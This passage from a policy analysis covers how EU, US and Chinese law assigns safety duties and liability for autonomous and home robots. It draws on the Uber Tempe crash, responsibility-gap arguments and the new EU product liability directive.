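Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an assessment by an outside body. One is safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The law also requires an outside assessment of such systems when they are built into a machine.

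A safety function is a protective measure, such as stopping when someone comes near. An outside body would therefore have to check a learned monitor like the one Sun and colleagues built for emergency stops, if it counts as self-evolving, but not the much larger network that moves the robot's arms. A manufacturer can avoid the compulsory check by using ordinary sensors and fixed code for the safety functions. This is probably good for safety, because engineers know how to test such parts, but it means nobody outside the company has to examine how well the robot judges what is dangerous in a kitchen.

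The Machinery Regulation also requires a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software, kept for five years after each upload. Both kinds of record may be used only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The Regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them. The records also might not explain why a robot broke a cabinet in a family's home, since that can happen without the safety software making any decision.

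### A way to supervise, with nobody on watch

A robot that moves around by itself must, where relevant, have what the Machinery Regulation calls a supervisory function. This is a device that sends information to a supervisor elsewhere and lets her stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position and state, but do nothing else. She can give these orders only when she can see the robot's working area, directly or through a camera. The device must give her a complete and accurate view of what the robot is doing and alert her to present or imminent dangers. The robot must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

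The definition describes this surveillance as "non permanent", so the robot may run while nobody is watching the screen. That seems sensible, because people are bad at watching machines that seldom fail, and designers are separately required to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration. But the arrangement depends on the robot detecting its own problems. The surveillance requirement also doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise or how long that person may take to respond.

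During NEO's booked sessions, 1X employees move the robot's arms remotely, which goes well beyond starting and stopping it. If NEO counts as machinery, the rules for remote control apply to those sessions, and the robot must stop automatically when the operator loses control or the signal fails.

A mobile robot must also either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, pets and obstacles near it, and in some cases do both. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, but a normal stop has to end with the power to the motors off, which makes a two-legged robot fall. The Regulation allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons if the machine monitors the stop. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This gives makers of humanoids some flexibility, but inspectors will have little to compare their solutions with until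 the ISO standard for balancing robots is published.

### The duties that left the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. These duties were to apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products exempt from almost all of them. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that lawmakers have empowered it to adopt.

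Some of the duties have a rough equivalent in machinery law already, while others have none:

- **Risk management.** The Machinery Regulation has its own risk assessment, though the AI Act asks for one that continues throughout the system's life.
- **Data governance.** Manufacturers would have had to check the quality of their training data and look for bias. Machinery law has no equivalent.
- **Documentation and instructions.** Machinery law already requires both.
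- **Automatic logs.** The equivalent is partial, because the one-year record covers only the safety software of self-evolving machines.
- **Human oversight.** A person would have had to be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Stop buttons and the supervisory function cover the last part. Nothing in machinery law addresses overreliance.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Machinery law requires protection against tampering, but a manufacturer doesn't have to state how accurate its AI is, for example how often it fails to detect a person.
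- **Quality management and monitoring after sale.** Machinery law has no general equivalent designed for AI.
- **Reporting serious incidents.** The AI Act sets a general deadline of 15 days. Manufacturers of machinery must tell the authorities about a dangerous product, but they have no such deadline for reporting an accident.

The amendment requires the Commission to carry over the AI Act's duties for manufacturers into machinery law, but it does not list the Act's duties for employers who use high-risk systems. Those employers would have had to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and to inform workers before starting to use the system. Machinery law mainly covers how companies design and sell machines, so it may never include these duties. General EU workplace law still requires employers to assess risks, train workers and consult them about safety, but it doesn't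 require anyone to supervise the AI.

### The unions' objection and the lawmakers' reply

Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They argue that lawmakers have replaced clear duties with rules that nobody has written yet, and that workers have no guarantee that the new rules won't be weaker. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI system should brake for people but fails to detect a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

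Lawmakers write in the amendment's preamble that applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps, and that the new rules must keep protection consistent with the AI Act. Mondaq's summary for businesses also describes the level of protection as equivalent. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those developed for the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that their AI meets the machinery requirements.

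Ståhl and Romani overstate two points. They write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but a forklift sold after January 2027 would have to record its braking decisions if its AI counted as self-evolving, though the driver still couldn't demand to see the record. They also describe a two-year limbo as if the move had caused it, but even if machinery had stayed where it was, no additional duties would have applied to the forklift's AI before 2 August 2028. The amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for all such products to that date, a year later than first planned, and the new machinery rules must apply by then too.

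Their argument about duplication is stronger. The same preamble states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" and lists three provisions that already let manufacturers combine the paperwork. The amendment also created a milder remedy for other products, letting the Commission lift individual AI Act duties where a product law protects people at least as well. Lawmakers could have left machinery under that arrangement.

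The interim standards are also weaker than they sound because, as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. A manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards next year will be able to show that it meets requirements that machinery law doesn't yet contain, but it would break no AI-specific rule by ignoring the standards.

Whether protection stays equal therefore depends on what the Commission writes and when it adopts it. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the machinery provisions, shows that Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028, and manufacturers might then have only four months' notice of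 the final wording. If the Commission misses the deadline, the AI Act's duties won't apply again in the meantime.

Before then, companies may be able to test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions. The amendment lets each EU country allow such tests, provided the company first agrees a test plan with the authorities.

### How the law classifies a home robot

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that already come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is a household appliance that contains a radio, so the radio law applies instead. The answer is less clear for a humanoid such as NEO, because the Regulation doesn't define "household appliance" and a machine that opens doors, carries glasses and may one day help a frail person dress does much more than a vacuum cleaner.

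If NEO counts as machinery, it must have the supervisory function and the other protections for mobile robots. If it counts as an appliance, it doesn't need that function or the one-year record, but the radio law still requires it to be safe.

Radio equipment stayed under the AI Act's direct rules, but a wireless home robot would usually not be subject to the high-risk duties, including human oversight, even after August 2028. Its AI is high-risk only if the law requires an outside body to assess the robot, and the radio law lets manufacturers assess health and safety themselves. That law requires an outside body mainly for other matters, such as use of the radio spectrum, when the manufacturer hasn't followed recognised standards. Under the amendment, an assessment required only for such reasons doesn't make the AI high-risk.

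Toys also stayed under the direct rules. Toy law requires an outside assessment in some cases, for instance when no recognised standard covers a toy's hazards, and AI that keeps such a toy safe could then be high-risk. As a result, AI duties could be stricter for the maker of a toy robot dog than for the maker of a 30-kilogram humanoid that carries kettles. Probably no one intended this, and the Commission or a court may read the rules differently.

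The owner has hardly any duties in either case. She doesn't have to assess risks, keep records or stay at home while the robot works.

### The United States and China

American law on robots at work mostly concerns the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. General federal rules cover machine guards and cutting the power during repairs, but there is no federal workplace standard specific to robots. Industry standards for robots are voluntary, though an inspector can use one as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. The law works well for hazards that engineers have understood for decades, such as a crushing arm, but less well for a new kind of mistake by a learned model, because an employer can argue that nobody had recognised the hazard.

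No American agency has to approve a home robot before a company sells it. Under consumer-product law, manufacturers, importers and sellers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The national framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, and *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) points out that it requires no disclosure.

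China has been quicker to write documents specifically for humanoid robots. In February 2026 a government committee published a standard system covering six areas of humanoid robotics and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body). Liu describes it as a framework of priorities for future standards, with no regular reporting on where robots work. The speed limit in China's first national standards for humanoids is only a recommendation. The binding duties come from general law, which requires employers to look for hazards and report accidents.

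| | Who must assess risk | Who must supervise | Who must keep records | Who must report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU workplace, from January 2027 | Manufacturer before sale, employer on site | Nobody has to watch; manufacturer provides a supervisory function for autonomous mobile robots | Manufacturer builds in the safety records; employer lists accidents | Employer, under national rules |
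| EU home | Manufacturer | Nobody | Manufacturer, for its technical file; safety records if the robot is self-evolving machinery | Manufacturer, for deaths and serious injuries |
| US workplace | Employer, in effect | No robot-specific duty | Employer, for injuries | Employer, within 8 hours for a death and 24 hours for a hospital admission |
| US home | Manufacturer, in effect | Nobody | No duty to log the robot's decisions | Manufacturer, importer and sellers, for serious hazards |
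| China, workplace | Employer | No robot-specific duty | Employer, for hazards it finds | Employer, within an hour |

Reporting is the duty these systems most commonly share, but nearly all reports follow an injury or a known defect. Near misses, such as a robot almost dropping a kettle on a child, usually don't appear in any public record.

### Is slow regulation the largest risk?

Liu, who directs embodied-AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, argues that the central risk of such robots is governance lag, the gap between how fast companies deploy them and how fast public institutions detect and respond to the effects. He says this risk comes first because it determines whether governments can detect and limit other harms, such as lost jobs, before they become entrenched. He calls the lag a "risk multiplier" but doesn't claim that it always does more harm than the other risks, and he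 accepts that some regulation already exists.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its safeguards for machinery will apply four years later if the Commission is on time. Liu ignores announcements and counts only steps such as a change in an enforceable duty, and by that test the lag is long. The ISO standard for balancing robots will also arrive after the first robots it covers.

His argument fits less well in other respects. EU lawmakers wrote rules for self-evolving machines in 2023, before most of the humanoid trials described earlier had begun. One reason they gave for the later postponement was that technical standards weren't ready. A faster deadline would not have produced a reliable test of a robot's judgement. Deployment has also been slow, so regulators who act in 2028 would be late for some robots but early for most of the thousand that Schaeffler wants by 2032.

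"Largest" is also hard to test, because Liu doesn't compare governance lag with any other risk. The harm a multiplier adds depends on the size of the danger it multiplies, so ranking governance lag would require knowing how often these robots hurt people.

That missing number is the best argument for Liu's view. He separates a lag in observing from lags in responding and in sharing out the gains and losses, and robot safety clearly shows the first. None of the duties in the table require anyone to publish how many humanoids work near people, for how many hours, or how often someone has to intervene, so nobody could calculate an injury rate from the information disclosed.

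Liu proposes that large users of robots report regularly which system and model version they run, where, for how many hours and on which tasks. He designed this mainly to track effects on jobs. In his warehouse example, which uses illustrative figures, a review might start when robots' hours rise by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 per cent. The example also includes safety incidents. If users also reported the number of interventions, regulators would have much of the information that Figure AI, Siemens and Hexagon have not published.

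If the law treats the home robot NEO as a household appliance, the AI Act's oversight duties will probably not apply to it in 2028 or later. Faster regulators would not change this, because the gap is in what the rules cover.

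## Who is responsible when a robot acting on its own causes harm?

When a defective robot injures someone, EU and American law let the injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Deciding who deserves blame is harder, because a robot with learned skills may do something that its designers never intended and its owner had no chance to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame in such cases.

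Blame is a moral judgement that a person acted badly. Liability is a legal duty to compensate the victim or, in criminal law, to accept punishment. Either can exist without the other, and neither guarantees an explanation, since a company can pay a victim's family without telling them what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, but the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who was responsible.

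### The argument that nobody is responsible

The classic argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a paper from 2004. One of his examples is an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that adjusts its own walk. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the apartment, and injures a small child. Matthias argues as follows that there may be nobody to blame:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.
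2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the user what the machine will do, so she answers for the result if it works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns during use can behave in ways its manufacturer can't predict. Its surroundings shape its behaviour, nobody can read what its neural network has stored, and learning by trial and error requires errors.
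4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has more information than a person, acts too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For a growing number of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.

Matthias adds that society can't avoid the problem by giving up such machines, because it needs them for jobs like medical diagnosis and traffic control.

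The claim about supervision is convincing because people are bad at monitoring machines that seldom fail. The claim about learning applies better to a robot that keeps learning in the home, such as Lee and colleagues' desk robot, than to one that changes only through the maker's updates. With updates, the maker can test the exact version that people will use, but not in every kitchen, so some unpredictability remains.

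The weakest part of the argument is its account of control. People decided to sell a heavy robot dog that could change its own gait, and to let it run near children, even though nobody could predict that it would hit this child on this afternoon. We blame someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground even though she can't control whom it bites. Matthias mentions this objection in a footnote about elevators that learn, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may be what matters most to the family of an injured child.

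Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions, because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But a maker can foresee harm without knowing where it will happen. Suppose that a company sells 10,000 home robots, each robot moves one hot pan a day, and one in a million of these moves burns somebody. The company should expect three or four burns a year, with about a 97 per cent chance of at least one. It can use this estimate to decide whether to let its robots move hot pans.

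His remaining defence is that there may be no safer system to choose. That is plausible for a vehicle on Mars, where a radio signal from Earth can take 20 minutes to arrive, but much less so for a toy dog or a robot that clears the table, since people can do that job themselves.

The reply doesn't settle every case. A company might test its robot thoroughly, warn buyers honestly and program it to avoid every danger its engineers could think of, and the robot might still hurt someone in an unforeseen way. If selling it was a reasonable decision, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias notes that society already accepts such accidents and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. The victim suffers a further injustice mainly if she has to pay for her own treatment, and strict liability can prevent that because it doesn't depend on fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility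 together, so his argument makes the legal problem look larger than it is.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people do find someone to blame after an accident with an automated system, but often pick the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

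One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Many news reports still focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation.

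Elish also explains how certification can shift blame onto people. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can officially have failed. A robot maker could shift blame in much the same way by telling owners in the manual to supervise the robot at all times, even though it sells the robot as a machine that works while they are out.

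Operators don't always take the blame when an automated system causes harm. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish expects operators to be blamed mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. She studies how people, particularly Americans, perceive blame, not what courts decide, and a few selected accidents can't show how often operators are blamed.

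Her worry is compatible with Matthias's argument. If it is unclear who had control, the person in the driver's seat is an easy answer.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official American accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

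| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 70 km/h | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause, with no braking and no alert | Looking down |
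| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits, the software didn't brake hard to soften the impact.

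The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Rough estimates from the NTSB's figures suggest that hard braking could have stopped it on that road in about 21 metres or, if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, slowed it to about 23 km/h at impact instead of 63.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during tests. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention.

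Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

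Only Vasquez was convicted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber found "no basis for criminal liability", but she gave no reasons in her letter (Polk, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019).

The outcome fits Elish's prediction quite well, but Vasquez wasn't purely a moral crumple zone, because she probably could have prevented the death by watching the road. Her lawyer told the judge that such an accident was inevitable with only one employee in the car. She was careless, but Uber had also designed a job in which carelessness was likely and then removed the systems that might have made up for it. A fair judgement would blame both her and Uber, but the criminal courts dealt only with her.

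The Tempe crash is a poor example of Matthias's gap. A machine that seems to act unpredictably may be following a bad rule that somebody wrote. In this case, engineers chose to have the system discard the tracking record, pause for a second and limit the braking, and Uber changed all three after the crash.

Investigators could establish this because the car had kept a detailed log and Uber handed it over. The video alone would have been misleading. Polk thought it probably didn't show the scene accurately, and the NTSB found that people could see considerably further at night than it showed. American law would have barred Herzberg's family from using the NTSB's report in a lawsuit for damages, so they would have needed the underlying records.

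### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product may keep learning after it is sold.

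A robot maker therefore can't defend itself just by saying that the robot learned the dangerous behaviour in the customer's home. Under the directive, the unpredictability that Matthias thought would excuse the manufacturer can be a reason to find the product unsafe.

The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026) goes through the other main changes:

- Software counts as a product however the company supplies it, including over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.
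- A maker normally escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a connected service under its control.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise.
- The claimant has three years from when she learns of the damage and its cause, and usually no more than ten years after the sale.

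A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This matters for robots controlled by trained models because a family could hardly find the fault among billions of numerical weights. The presumption would make their case easier to prove, but they would still need some evidence.

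The directive covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* adds that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older robot under the new rules. Two families with the same model could therefore have different rights for years.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by the same date, and many were late to start. By June 2026, ten had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Mondaq. Germany seems to have followed, since *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new German rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret the old national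 law in line with the directive where possible, but can't create a right that the old law clearly excludes.

The directive doesn't help much against people who use a robot carelessly. A separate 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove through its own disclosure rules and a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's behaviour. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a careless owner or remote operator still depend on each country's law.

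### Strict liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. In most states, a seller is strictly liable for harm caused by a product that was defective when it left the seller's hands. The defect may be a mistake in manufacturing, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. With robots controlled by a trained neural network, most disputes will probably be about design, since every copy of the network is the same and was built as intended.

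In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. She may not be able to say how the robot's neural network should have been designed differently, but she can point to a missing safeguard outside it, such as a rule against carrying hot liquids near children. That rule would be inexpensive to add, which would help her case, but a rule that made the robot nearly useless would be less persuasive.

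Supplying robots as a service complicates liability. Strict liability developed for goods, while people who provide services are usually liable only if they were careless. Charging a monthly fee, such as NEO's $499, probably doesn't by itself protect the maker from strict liability, because many US states treat companies that lease out products like sellers. But a booked session in which an employee steers the robot looks much more like a service. If the robot's model runs on the company's own computers, the company could argue that the model is a service too. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, while the EU directive classifies it as one.

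An injured worker often sues the robot's maker because she usually can't sue her employer for negligence. She gives up that right in exchange for workers' compensation, in which the employer's insurance pays for her treatment and part of her lost wages, whoever was at fault. These benefits normally don't cover pain and suffering. If she has $40,000 in medical bills and loses $30,000 in wages, insurance that covers the bills and two thirds of the wages would pay $60,000. To get the remaining $10,000, or anything for the pain, she has to sue someone other than her employer.

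The maker may therefore face a lawsuit even when the employer made the worst decision, such as giving one person too many robots to supervise. Some states reduce the maker's payment to reflect the employer's share of the fault, but others don't. This shifts claims from the people on site to the company that supplied the machine, the opposite of Elish's crumple zone.

### A hot pan and a burned child

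Suppose a family in the EU buys a home robot in 2027. One evening the father is frying onions when the doorbell rings. He turns off the stove and leaves the kitchen. Nobody has told the robot to move the pan, but it infers that he has finished cooking and moves the pan to a low table, slowly and without touching anyone. The man's four-year-old daughter grabs the pan and burns her hand.

The strongest claim is against the maker. People are surely entitled to expect that a home robot won't put a hot pan within a small child's reach. The daughter doesn't have to prove that any engineer was careless, and she can claim for the burn and for psychological harm that a doctor recognises. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim from the company that imported the robot.

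If another company supplied the neural network, the family can also claim against that supplier, arguing that the network was a defective part. The supplier may answer that its model was never meant to decide by itself what is safe, and that the maker should have added limits. The family doesn't have to settle that argument if the robot as a whole was defective. If the network was free, open-source software developed outside any business, the directive excludes its developer, but the maker that built it into a commercial robot can still be liable.

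A claim against a remote operator makes sense only if one was connected. If she moved the pan herself, or saw the robot moving it and had time to stop it, she may have been negligent, and her employer would normally have to pay for her mistake. If she saw only half a second of blurred video, blaming her would repeat the problem Elish describes. If nobody was connected, the maker can't escape liability by saying that remote help was available at other times.

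Whether the father was also careless depends on what he knew. Leaving a hot pan at the back of a stove for a minute is ordinary behaviour, but less so if he had seen the robot move pans before. Under the directive, another person's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the child, although the maker may try to recover some of the money from the father under national law. He might also never make a claim on the child's behalf. Elish warns that people who believe an accident was their fault may not use their legal rights, and a father who left the room will probably blame himself.

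| Claim against | What the family would have to show | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robot was unsafe and this caused the burn | Camera images, the planner's subgoals, software version, test results, earlier complaints |
| Model supplier | The model itself was defective | Model version, the limits the supplier disclosed, changes the maker made |
| Remote operator | She was connected and careless | Times of connection, her commands, the video she saw and its delay |
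| Father | He ignored a danger he knew about | The robot's settings, earlier alerts, instructions he had given |

To reproduce the robot's movement exactly, an expert might need the camera images, any random numbers the model used, and the exact software version. An overnight update could replace that version before anyone asks for it.

The records may also be deleted before the family makes a claim. The family has three years to do so, but the Machinery Regulation requires the safety data from some robots to be kept for only one. Even in that year, it is unclear whether the family could get the data, because the Regulation reserves them for national authorities, while the liability directive lets courts order disclosure. The family should write to the maker as soon as possible and ask it to preserve all records.

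A court can't order a maker to hand over a log that never existed, so makers might be tempted to record as little as possible. The presumption for technically complex cases should weaken that temptation, because a court could presume a defect when missing records make it harder to prove one. A good log can also help the maker, for example by showing that the father had overridden a warning.

Blame is a separate question from compensation. If the maker's tests had shown the robot leaving hot pans within reach and the company sold it anyway, its managers clearly deserve blame. If nobody had foreseen an unfinished dinner, a low table and a child together, the company may owe the family money without having acted badly. It should still explain to the family what happened and change the robot for other customers.

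### The same mistake in a factory

In a factory, there is often an integrator between the robot's maker and its user. This company installs the robot, connects it to other machines and sets its limits. Suppose a robot moves a hot metal part from the line to a bench without being instructed to, and a worker burns her hand on it. The integrator had extended the robot's working area to include the bench.

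Under the EU directive, a company counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it. The worker could therefore claim against the integrator if extending the area was a substantial modification. The integrator would reply that it only used a setting the maker had provided. The important records would be the robot's settings before and after installation, the integrator's risk assessment and the maker's instructions on where the robot may put hot parts. The employer should also have a list of later changes, because its own staff may have moved the bench.

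In the United States, a worker injured by a robot would receive workers' compensation and could sue both the maker and the integrator that installed it, who would probably blame each other. Her position is worse if her employer's own engineers installed the robot, because she usually can't sue her employer, and the maker can argue that the robot was safe until those engineers changed it. If the court agrees, she gets her medical costs and part of her wages, but no compensation for pain.
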